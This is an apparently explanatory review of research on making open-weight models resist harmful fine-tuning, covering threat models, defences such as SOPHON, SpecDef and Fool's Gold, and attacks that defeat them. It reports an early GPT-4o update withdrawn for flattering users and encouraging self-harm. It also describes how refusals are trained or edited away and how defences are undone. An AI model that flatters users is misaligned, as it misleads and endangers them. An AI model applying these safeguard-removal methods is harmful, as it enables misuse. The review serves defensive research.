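# Preventing released models from being fine-tuned for harmful tasks: the adversary, the defender and the system they are assumed to share

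## Fine-tuning, open weights and the misuse problem

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People often fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A company might fine-tune a chatbot to answer questions about its products, while someone else might fine-tune a model to produce material that its developer tried to prevent.

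Since 2022, researchers have looked for ways to alter a model before release so that fine-tuning it for chosen harmful tasks fails or takes more resources than it is worth. Each defence assumes a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, know and can do, and what the defender can do about it. Researchers also use the broader term "system model" for their assumptions about what each party holds and controls, and the order in which the parties act. The order matters because the defender acts only once, before release, and the attacker can then work on a private copy for as long as they like.

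### How training and fine-tuning work

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies and adds with are its parameters, or weights. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random, so the output is useless at first.

Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the model is. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. One can then work out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, and a gradient step moves every parameter a little way downhill:

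θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The loss fluctuates if η is too large, and training is slow if it is too small.

Each step normally uses a small batch of examples. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, which takes 313 steps with 10,000 examples and batches of 32. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. The formula above is the simplest one. Adam, a common alternative, also keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each parameter its own step size.

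Fine-tuning is ordinary training from a better starting point, a pre-trained model. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) splits it into three choices: how much of the pre-trained model to copy, which parameters to update, and which optimizer and settings to use. A user can copy the whole model, or all but the last layer or layers, which then start again from random values. The defender has to build a defence without knowing which combination the attacker will pick, so it has to withstand any of them.

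Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for each one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs much less memory. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 12,288 by 12,288, it holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B is 12,288 by 4 and A is 4 by 12,288, so together they hold about 98,000. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the number of trainable parameters about 10,000-fold and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Running the adapted model still requires the original one.

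LoRA makes a much smaller change to a model than full fine-tuning does, and on very large datasets it teaches the model less. But *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning as a service, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It needed a learning rate about ten times higher and worked best when applied to all the layers. Most people who fine-tune have small datasets, including those who do it for harmful tasks.

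### Why pre-training helps honest and dishonest users alike

Developers pre-train today's leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning builds on what a model learned in pre-training. An image generator that can already draw faces only has to learn one more face, and a language model that already writes fluent English only has to learn a subject or a style. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (MBZUAI, 2026), a university's introduction to the topic, therefore advises application builders to start from an open model instead of training one from scratch.

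The gradient step in fine-tuning does not depend on what the examples are for. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that one person adapts into a teaching tool and an oppressive government adapts to identify dissidents. The paper also offers a way to measure how much pre-training helps each of them: the performance a pre-trained model reaches after adaptation on a given number of examples, minus the performance a randomly initialised model reaches with the same examples and the same hyperparameter search. For an ordinary pre-trained model and a handful of examples, the difference is usually large. A developer who plans to publish the weights would like the difference to be zero for harmful tasks and unchanged for other tasks.

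Deepfakes show how little a dishonest user now needs. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a site where people share image models, for variants tagged "Celebrity" by their uploaders. They found 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022, and 80% carried the LoRA tag. Many uploaders wrote that they had used as few as 20 pictures of a person. One video tutorial promised a result in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer can have. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled by hand about 2,000 deepfake variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of these, 96% depicted women, and there was no sign that anyone depicted had consented. Not all the targets on Civitai were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

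These figures come from names, tags and descriptions. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so the study doesn't show how many abusive images the models produced. It also leaves out models that people trained but didn't share. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. A defence against this misuse would have to work against prolific uploaders as well as people with a single target and little time.

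### What the usual safeguards lose once weights are public

Governments and developers had several measures against misuse before anyone tried to build resistance into the weights, and Henderson and colleagues reviewed each one.

Export controls limit who can buy certain hardware and, more rarely, software. They affect pre-training, which takes large numbers of specialised chips, but do much less to limit adaptation, because users can store a model's weights at lower precision and run or fine-tune it on ordinary machines. Software controls can also be too narrow. Henderson and colleagues describe a 2020 US rule on programs that analyse satellite images, which applies only to software that meets four detailed criteria. A general-purpose model falls outside the rule, although somebody had already adapted one to analyse such images. The newest US rule, which BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's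 export-control bureau, released in November, covers remote access to advanced chips and servers in other countries. That closes a gap for people who need a data centre, but not for those who can run LoRA on a home computer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, still sees a use for such controls, but only at the right chokepoints.

Controlled access means the developer decides who gets the model. Meta gave its early Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, but it soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A stricter version keeps the weights on the company's servers and lets users send requests through an API, so the company can watch for abuse, cut people off and withdraw a bad model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI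 releases on this last point. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes a middle course, widening access in stages from a monitored interface to fine-tuning on the company's own servers and then, if the evidence allows, to the weights. This gives the developer time and information, and every stage except the last can be reversed. The approach also depends on what competitors do because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, a malicious user can simply take an equally capable model if one is openly available.

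Licences are weaker still, because they work only on people who obey them or who can be found and sued. OpenRAIL, a family of licences for open models, forbids uses such as defamation and disinformation, but the developer may be unable to detect a breach, and the user may live in a country where no court will act on it. Hosting sites can also enforce their own rules, and sometimes they do so well. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models of photorealistic minors there. Hugging Face's rules leave gaps. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The platform bans models designed for cyberattacks, but that ban does not necessarily cover models without safeguards.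 It removed one model that its maker had advertised for attacks, while similar ones stayed up. Removing a model also does not affect the copies people already have.

Output filters are separate programs that check what a model produces. Stable Diffusion came with one that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image, and users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code. The same filter would be worth having behind an API, where users cannot access the code.

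Safety training is the only one of these measures that stays in place when the weights are released. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. A cleverly worded prompt can get around the refusals even in a closed model, and with open weights a user can also train them away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained them out of OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Thinking Machines made similar variants of its Inkling models and concluded that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for open weights.

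Henderson and colleagues think these measures have some value, since each makes misuse somewhat harder. They also do not want developers to stop publishing models, because outside researchers study them for safety, among other things. But they argue that weights will get out sooner or later, by release or by leak, so some protection should be built into the weights and still work after the attacker has begun to train.

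### From non-transferable learning to tamper resistance

The first methods of this family had a commercial purpose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to help developers prove that a model was theirs and control what customers did with it. A customer with permission to use a model could apply it to any data at all, so they trained the model to do badly on data that the permission did not cover. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey of the work that followed, give the basic objective as

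minimise over θ: L_source(θ) − λ · L_target(θ)

The first term is the loss on data where the model should work, the second is the loss on data where it should fail, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula applies to the parameters as the developer publishes them, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model will change them. Deng and colleagues report that a few samples from the forbidden data are enough to make such a model perform well again. Researchers were slow to check this. Of the eleven methods from 2022 to 2024 that Hong and colleagues tabulate, only three came with a test of fine-tuning on the target data, and all three date from 2024. Harmless data can also be enough to undo the protection, and one attack in the survey did so with less than 10% of the source data.

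Task blocking, which Henderson and colleagues first circulated in 2022, focuses on what a model can do after fine-tuning. It aims to produce a model that is no more useful to an adversary for a specified harmful task than starting from scratch, but still works for everything else. They tested it on a very small language model, trying to preserve its ability to recognise people's professions from short biographies while making it useless for identifying their gender. After fine-tuning, with up to 50 trials to find good settings, the blocked model identified gender about as badly as a randomly initialised one. The experiment covered only one pair of tasks, and they presented it as a first step.

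In 2024, Deng and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers and generators. Their method, SOPHON, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning runs. Their system model has a defender, who can modify the model and collect samples of the forbidden task, and an adversary, who can fine-tune the published model in any way. Much of the vocabulary comes from them. The restricted domain is the task or data for which fine-tuning should fail, and the original domain is where the model must keep working. Intactness means that the protected model does about as well as before in the original domain. Non-transferability means that it does badly in the restricted domain as released, and non-fine-tunability means that it still does badly there after the adversary has fine-tuned it. Non-transferability is the special case of non-fine-tunability in which the adversary's fine-tuning changes nothing.

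Work on language models uses different terms. Wallace and colleagues introduced "malicious fine-tuning" to cover both training away a model's refusals and training it to be more capable in a dangerous field such as biology. They were measuring how dangerous gpt-oss could become, and did not propose a defence. The distinction still matters for defences, because a method that protects refusals may do nothing to stop an attacker from adding new knowledge.

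Tamper resistance is the broadest of the terms. It covers how well a safeguard survives any change to a model's weights or internal states, including pruning (deleting parameters) and merging two models as well as fine-tuning. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result Casper and colleagues know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The gap may be narrower than it sounds, because each step can use many examples, and 300 steps with batches of 32 use 9,600. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to increase the time, money or effort this takes. They note that even thousands of steps can take minutes and tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows how much the difficulty of collecting the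 training data would hinder an attacker.

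## The defender: naming the restricted task and stating what can be controlled

How far a defender can raise an attacker's costs depends on what the defender has to work with. Papers on the subject differ about this more than their shared vocabulary suggests, so it helps to treat the defender's side as a form with blanks. Deng and colleagues fill in the blanks briefly for SOPHON:

| What to state | SOPHON's defender |
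|---|---|
| Which task to restrict, and who decides | The defender decides, going by "well-recognized unethical applications" |
| What data the defender holds | Samples from the restricted domain, plus data from the original domain |
| What the defender may change | The pre-trained model, before release |
| What the defender controls after release | Nothing, since the adversary can fine-tune in any way |

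By November 2026, the usual assumptions about the defender had hardly changed. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who has full access to the model before release and a stand-in set of harmful data, but no control after release. They also require that a benign user can still adapt the model to unrelated tasks. This adds a third party to the threat model, and a defender should also state what that user needs.

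### How wide to draw the restriction

Deng and colleagues illustrate the choice of scope with a model that someone might fine-tune to classify people by race from pictures of their faces. They offer two ways to suppress this. The first uses the pictures and their race labels, and blocks only classification by race, so the model can still learn to identify gender, for example. The second uses the pictures alone and pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability. Without labels it cannot separate one task from another, so it blocks every classification task on faces.

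The wider version of the restricted task includes tasks nobody objects to, such as checking whether the people in a photo have their eyes open. A defender might still prefer it, fearing that attackers will relabel the same pictures by another sensitive trait.

The face example is based on reasoning about how the two losses work. In the experiments, the restricted classification tasks were recognising everyday objects and reading digits. Faces were restricted only in the image generator, and the restriction covered pictures of faces in general. A generator protected this way should therefore be bad at making portraits of invented people as well as deepfakes.

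A narrow restriction can fail to prevent the harm that motivated it. Henderson and colleagues blocked the task of identifying gender from biographies because governments could use such a classifier to find members of a group. They point out that a government could do the same harm by identifying another feature that correlates closely with the trait.

With language models, the restricted domain is often harmful text in general, and its boundary is harder to define. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) leave the definition of harm to the defender, who picks a measure, such as the score from a toxicity classifier, and sets the highest acceptable value. They also suggest that later work could cover health, law, finance and military uses, which are risky without being plainly harmful. Most people who fine-tune a model on medical questions are presumably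 honest, so restricting that use would mainly affect them.

### Who decides

Henderson and colleagues let the model's creator decide which tasks to restrict. Their method needs a harmful use that somebody has already identified, and they compare identifying it to red teaming, in which a company's own people play the attacker to find weaknesses. They accept that choosing the tasks is a value judgement that can carry biases and should draw on a range of perspectives. Rosati and colleagues add that a definition of harm can protect some groups at the expense of others.

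In reply, Henderson and colleagues point out that the licences of open models already list forbidden uses, so developers make such judgements anyway. This is fair, but restrictions in the weights are less flexible than those in a licence. A developer can exempt a hospital or a bias researcher from a licence by writing them a letter, but exempting them from a restriction in the weights would require giving them an unprotected copy, which might leak.

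Naming tasks in advance also leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Henderson and colleagues worry that people will become over-confident in a model that resists a few known misuses. A developer who announces that a model resists fine-tuning should therefore name the tasks this covers, since the model may be as easy as ever to adapt to others.

### What data the defender holds

To block a task in this way, a defender normally needs examples of it, but collecting them carries risks. Henderson and colleagues mention the danger of gathering harmful data in one place and the effect on the people who have to label it. Rosati and colleagues note that examples of fraud are hard to find and that a researcher who assembles them could help attackers. They suggest keeping such datasets private, licensing them strictly, using data that is already public, or inventing toy domains that only imitate harm.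 Toy domains are the safest option, but a defence that works on one may not work on a real harmful task.

The attacker will also have different examples from the defender. Deng and colleagues allowed for this by splitting each restricted training set in half, using one half to protect the model and the other to attack it in testing. Both halves still come from the same collection, and Rosati and colleagues call success in this kind of test in-domain generalisation. They also describe a harder test, cross-domain generalisation, in which a defender who prepared with toxic text might face an attacker who trains on harmful questions and answers. As an intermediate test, they suggest holding back one category of a harmful dataset, such as animal abuse, and attacking with that. Li and colleagues found that four existing methods protected much less well when the attacker's data or training differed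 from what the defender had simulated.

Some defenders have examples without labels, and some have no examples at all. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Probe-Me-Not*, built a version of a defence called EncoderLock for each situation. EncoderLock protects an encoder, the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. In their setting, users leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its features, which is known as probing. EncoderLock aims to make the features useless for the restricted domain, whatever classifier the user trains.

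A defender with labelled images changes the weights that matter a lot for the restricted domain and little for the original one, then trains a new classifier to see how much information is left, and repeats the process. A defender with unlabelled images changes the weights so that different restricted images produce features that are hard to tell apart.

In the third version the defender has only a theme, such as "military vehicles". GPT-4 turns the theme into ten prompts, an image generator uses them to make 1,000 pictures, and the defender treats the pictures as unlabelled data. Ding and colleagues tried all three versions on ResNet-18, a small image network whose original domain was ten classes of ordinary photographs. The test attacker trained a classifier on a real dataset of military vehicles.

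| What the defender had | Accuracy on military vehicles | Accuracy in the original domain |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.55% | 96.59% |
| Labelled images | 11.48% | 94.17% |
| Unlabelled images | 18.34% | 93.43% |
| Only a theme | 23.69% | 92.86% |

The theme alone worked surprisingly well here, but the wording of the prompts mattered. The attacker reached 38.61% with GPT-4's first set of prompts, but only 23.69% after GPT-4 rewrote the prompts whose pictures looked too much alike. With prompts from military enthusiasts, the attacker reached 41.81%.

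Labels made a much bigger difference when the original and restricted domains were close. In one test, the original domain was photographs of house numbers and the restricted domain was computer-generated digits. The labelled version cut the attacker's accuracy from 96.96% to 15.66%, while the unlabelled version cut it only to 94.01%. But on a larger public encoder from Facebook, the unlabelled version did better, holding the attacker to 18.15% accuracy on military vehicles, compared with 21.56% for the labelled version.

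Ding and colleagues also tested three kinds of pictures that they did not want to restrict. Accuracy fell little on animals and ordinary vehicles, but it fell more on weapons from a video game, whichever version they used. Heat maps of the parts of a picture that the encoder relied on suggest why. The unprotected encoder recognised a tank mainly by its gun barrel, while the encoder with labelled protection relied on the tracks. The defender had named military vehicles, but part of what the encoder lost was its use of gun barrels, which also help to tell one firearm from another.

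All these results assume that the attacker can query the encoder but cannot see or change its weights. This assumption is reasonable for an encoder on a company's server or inside a locked product. It does not hold for the Facebook encoder, which anyone can download and fully fine-tune. Ding and colleagues tested only probing.

### What the defender controls after release

A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service has many more options than one that publishes weights. Customers send in their data and the company runs the training, so it can reject some of the data, change the training method or repair the model afterwards. The customers also pay for each run. Henderson and colleagues note that many research groups lack the computing infrastructure to run such a service.

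Researchers designed some defences for hosted services, and only parts of these are useful in an open release. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how defences erode under continued training, considers only the components that a developer can apply before publishing the weights. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Immunity* that an attacker who has the weights can ignore the other components, which require the user either to train in a prescribed way or to run a repair after training.

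A defence completed before fine-tuning starts can be used for both hosted fine-tuning and open releases. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tested one called BECON, which flattens the harmful loss around the released weights so that each training step achieves less. In their hosted setting, harmful examples are mixed in with a customer's harmless data. In their open setting, the attacker trains on harmful data alone and can vary the training settings. The attacker in the open setting is stronger, so success in the hosted setting is weak evidence that the defence will work in an open release. BECON is meant to slow harmful fine-tuning and does not rule it out.

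Huang and colleagues propose an option between the two, in which the provider publishes a model with most weights open and trainable but keeps a small safety component locked, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with the computation around it. The component sits after the model's last Transformer layer. When the model answers a question, the component passes information on unchanged. During fine-tuning, if a training example looks harmful, the component stops the gradient from reaching the earlier layers, so the example doesn't update them.

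To decide what looks harmful, the component uses the vector h that reaches it from the layer before. The provider runs known harmful examples through the model, collects their vectors, and builds a fixed matrix W from directions that those vectors barely use. For these examples hW is therefore close to zero. The component computes

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and blocks the gradient when r(h) is no higher than a threshold τ. In the main tests, Huang and colleagues set τ to the highest value of r among the provider's harmful examples, so the component blocked every one of them.

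The design is motivated by a layer that multiplies h by the number s = hWhᵀ. Its gradient vanishes when hW is zero. A second module then divides by s to keep the model's answers the same. But if the two modules cancel out, the gradient through the pair is also the same as it would be without them, at least wherever s is above zero. The blocking therefore has to come from the explicit check on r(h), which is an instruction added to the training process and does not follow from the weights.

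The defence therefore depends heavily on what the threat model excludes. Huang and colleagues leave out attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the locked component, because they argue this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That holds only if the lock is good, and theirs is unfinished. They tried merging the component with a neighbouring layer, but describe this as a preliminary feasibility check. The assumption that attackers won't tamper with it is easier to meet in a hosted service, where the provider can keep the component on its own servers. The threat model also assumes that the attacker has a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples, and uses only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

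Within these limits, harmful fine-tuning did not raise the protected models' rate of harmful answers in any of the six combinations of model and dataset, but the attacker trained on examples that the provider had already used to set up the defence. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, an unprotected Llama model's rate rose from 1% to 74%, while the protected model's stayed at 1%. On two of the three datasets, the attacker used the same 100 examples that the provider had used to build W. On the third, the provider had used the attacker's examples either to build W or to set τ. Since the defence blocked every harmful gradient, the models could hardly have changed.

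Huang and colleagues also continued to train a protected model on data unlike the provider's examples used to set τ, and kept τ fixed. At the two lower learning rates, the component still blocked all the harmful examples after this training, but at the highest, 3 × 10⁻⁴, it blocked none. The attacker chooses the learning rate, so a provider cannot count on the lower ones.

### What honest users need

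People who download an open model for legitimate purposes want it to work as published, and many also want to fine-tune it. The early papers mostly tested whether the model still worked. Deng and colleagues report that SOPHON lowered a classifier's accuracy in the original domain from 99.6% to 96.2%. They did not test whether the classifier could still learn a new, permitted task.

Henderson and colleagues leave that ability to future work, apart from one small test. Their blocked model learned to recognise professions from a few examples better than an ordinary model did, but they admit it had an advantage because the protection procedure had already trained it on professions. They take the result as evidence that a model can be hard to adapt to one task and easy to adapt to another, and say that finding such a model without training on the permitted task remains to be done.

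Rosati and colleagues treat the ability to learn harmless tasks as a separate condition, which they call trainability. It is optional, because a model that can't be fine-tuned for any task still prevents attackers from fine-tuning it for harmful ones. But they expect that honest users of such a model would feel pressure to undo the defence so they could do their work. If one of them then published the undefended model, attackers could download it.

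Rosati and colleagues test trainability by training a protected and an unprotected model on the same harmless data and checking whether both reach similar performance after a similar number of steps. They recommend using tasks that the model does badly before training, because a model that already does well could pass the test even if it had lost its ability to learn.

Several later defences come with some test of whether the protected model can still learn harmless tasks. *SDD* (2025), which presents a method that makes a language model deteriorate under harmful fine-tuning, reports that protected and unprotected models performed about equally well after harmless fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON largely preserves the ability to learn harmless tasks. Ding and colleagues trained a new classifier for each of their tests on animals, vehicles and weapons, but they kept the underlying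 encoder fixed, so their results don't show what would happen if a user fine-tuned the whole model.

Huang and colleagues measured the share of safe examples that the locked component lets through, which doesn't show how well the model learns from them. The share was 100% on two datasets. On BeaverTails, where safe and harmful examples are harder to tell apart, it was 79% for one model and 69% for the other, so an honest user with similar data could lose nearly a third of it. The share can fall when the provider builds W from more harmful examples. In a test on BeaverTails with the component set to block 95% of harmful examples, all the safe ones got through when the provider used about 200 harmful examples to build W, but only a little over 60% did when it used 500.

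## The adversary: stating aim, access, knowledge and budget

A restriction that burdens honest users is worth having only if it stops somebody. Deng and colleagues describe the adversary SOPHON should stop in three sentences. The adversary wants a model that performs well in the restricted domain, and fine-tunes the published model on samples from that domain. The adversary may know that the model has SOPHON's protection, and can use any fine-tuning strategy to get around it.

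Henderson and colleagues describe the attacker's work as a search. The attacker has a set of adaptation procedures, F, which can include plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a search over the settings, and more advanced methods. The size of F roughly represents the attacker's resources. The attacker tries the procedures and keeps the best result:

max over f in F of M(f(θ̃, Dₙ))

Here θ̃ stands for the weights the defender published, Dₙ for the attacker's n examples of the harmful task, f for one procedure from the set, and M for a score of how well the resulting model does the task.

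The formula takes the maximum over fine-tuning procedures because an attacker can discard failed attempts. Suppose that nine procedures out of ten leave a model's accuracy at 10%, while the tenth raises it to 80%. The average is 17%, but an attacker who tries all ten can keep the model with 80% accuracy. Deng and colleagues wrote SOPHON's training objective as an average over fine-tuning strategies, so a model can do well on it even if one strategy still works.

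### The defender moves first

Because the defender acts only once, the attacker can look at the released weights before deciding how to train and for how long. A failed attempt uses up some computing time, but the attacker can start again from a fresh copy.

A defender might respond by simulating longer attacks while protecting the model. *A Few Steps Further* argues that this isn't enough, because the attacker chooses a budget second and can always exceed the one the defender simulated. The protection therefore has to hold at budgets larger than those used to build it. Henderson and colleagues achieved this with a very small model, whose protection held after attacks of up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning although they had simulated only 16. But the six defences in *A Few Steps Further* all weakened as training went on.

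The attacker can also wait for better tools. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that some newer optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, made earlier defences very easy to undo. One of them, Muon, dates from 2024, so nobody could have simulated it when Henderson and colleagues first circulated task blocking in 2022.

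### Accidents and attacks

Some people weaken a model's safeguards without intending to. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well language models keep their safeguards, separates accidental from malicious tampering. In the accidental case, a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data for a good purpose, and the model becomes more willing to answer harmful requests as a side effect. In the malicious case, the person intends that effect.

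Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish two settings in which a developer might use a defence. In the safety regime there is no adversary, and the defence should prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards harder to remove by mistake. In the security regime, motivated attackers have varying skill and budgets.

The regime affects which tests are informative. In the safety regime, an honest user picks settings for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, so the developer mainly needs to know how often common settings damage those safeguards, and an average is a reasonable measure. In the security regime, a motivated attacker will look for a setting that works, so the developer needs Henderson and colleagues' maximum.

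Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, magnifies parts of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning makes the model break down. At high enough strength, this happened at every learning rate they tried. But an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. In their test on a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the strongest version raised the memory needed from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which a good home computer can still provide. They conclude that even a defence that demanded a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill and few resources, and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

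SpecDef also has a drawback in the safety regime. Because it blocks training on all data, it protects honest users from accidents by preventing them from fine-tuning the model at all. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later work could confine the effect to particular kinds of data.

### What a malicious user wants and can reach

An attacker who fine-tunes a classifier wants high accuracy on the restricted task. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model wants it to comply with harmful requests and remain competent, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its fluency is of little use. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability, and *A Few Steps Further* defines the attacker's goal in the same way. A defender can try to prevent either the compliance or the competence.

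An open release gives everyone what *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls white-box access, which lets an attacker change the architecture, the loss and the way the model generates text. Someone who steals the weights gets the same access. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service have only black-box access.

Access also determines whether the attacker has to hide the harmful data. An attacker using a hosted service has to get harmful examples past the company's checks, and researchers have designed attacks that disguise the examples or mix a few into harmless data. Hossain and colleagues included several of these attacks in their tests but used only harmful data, because nobody checks what a person does with their own copy of a model.

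### Knowledge of the defence

The safest assumption is that the attacker knows how the defence works. Deng and colleagues published SOPHON's code, for example, and a developer who wants outsiders to trust a defence will often have to explain it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore recommends testing with adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows the method. If a defence relies on the attacker following gradients, the defender should also test it with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss.

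SOPHON's adversary "may be informed" of the protection, but the experiments make little use of this knowledge. Deng and colleagues varied ordinary settings such as the optimizer and batch size, which an attacker might do without having heard of SOPHON. Knowing about a defense can make a large difference, since SpecDef resisted ordinary fine-tuning but not an attacker who understood how it worked.

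### Knowledge of the subject: Fool's Gold

Attackers also differ in what they know about the harmful subject. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the weights, knows the defence and removes the model's refusals, but doesn't know the right answers. Someone who asks for a dangerous chemical procedure, for example, may be unable to tell whether a quantity or temperature is correct. Russinovich trains the model so that, once its refusals are gone, it tends to give fluent answers that get something critical wrong.

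Russinovich defends against abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the internal signal behind a model's refusals. This attack involves no training and takes minutes on consumer hardware. To protect a model, he simulates the edit and trains the model to give false answers in the edited state. Other parts of the training keep the released model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as before.

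He tested whether the simulation was necessary by training two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to produce a harmless marker phrase:

| How the model learned the phrase | Answers with the phrase before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| With the attack simulated | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| With ordinary training | 78.31% | 0.14% |

So the simulation produced a habit that stayed almost hidden until the attack, while the attack suppressed the habit the model had learned in the ordinary way.

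When the defence used false answers about chemical and biological hazards, seven of eight models met the targets Russinovich had set. An automated judge found a fatal flaw in the procedure in 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defence. Russinovich argues that acting on an answer in these fields takes time and money, so a source that is often wrong, with no indication of where, is of little use even if some of its answers are right.

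An attacker can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on what Russinovich calls the attacker's information budget. Some attackers cannot check anything, some can check a value that the model suggests, and some have another source of correct values. On Qwen3-14B, an attacker who could not check anything and combined 64 answers by majority vote got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts. An attacker who could check every element of 64 answers would get a fully correct procedure for 41.7%. Attackers got considerably more from some of the other models.

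Russinovich excludes attackers who can supply the correct values themselves, including those who fine-tune the model on verified examples, because they already have what the defence withholds. This is convincing for attackers who have a complete procedure. Many real attackers will have only part of one, but they could use published sources to correct some of the false values. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a language model trained to have no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or a scientific paper.

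The defence also fails if an unprotected copy of the same model is public, so it suits only first releases. The experiments used models that were already public as stand-ins for unreleased ones. A false procedure could itself be dangerous, and Russinovich says safe use would need closer supervision of what the false answers contain than he has achieved.

### Data and skill

Henderson and colleagues distinguish attackers who have few examples from those who have plenty. If examples are scarce and expensive to collect, a defender can try to make the model learn less from each one. If examples are cheap, even a randomly initialised model may learn the task eventually, and a defence can only increase the computation required. Henderson and colleagues studied the first case and left the second to later work. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* instead assumes that the attacker has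 enough data to succeed.

That assumption is realistic for removing refusals. The attacker in *A Few Steps Further* trained on 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset that anyone can download. A shortage of data is more plausible for specialised knowledge, where few examples exist and only an expert can check them.

Few papers specify how skilled their attacker is. Henderson and colleagues list talent, data and computing power as resources that a defence should make an attacker need more of, but their experiment doesn't measure talent. People without the skill to remove a defence can download someone else's unprotected copy, and Russinovich reports that abliterated versions of essentially every popular open model appear within days of its release. A defence that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may achieve little if the other one publishes the unprotected model, so a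 threat model should describe the most skilled person who is likely to share their work.

### Computing budget, and who is left out

Papers usually express the budget as a number of training steps. *Representation Noising* (2024), which presents a defence for language models, calls a defence viable if the attacker would need more steps than their time or computing power allows. To apply this test, a defender needs some idea of how many steps attackers can run. *A Few Steps Further* borrows from research on adversarial inputs the rule of thumb that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

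The number of attempts matters as well as the length of each one. Henderson and colleagues gave the attacker 50 trials in which to vary the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. The attacker had few training examples but could compare the trials on a large evaluation set. A real attacker might not have such a set, so this made the test harder for the defence. Hossain and colleagues used 40 trials for each of nine attacks, or 360 per model.

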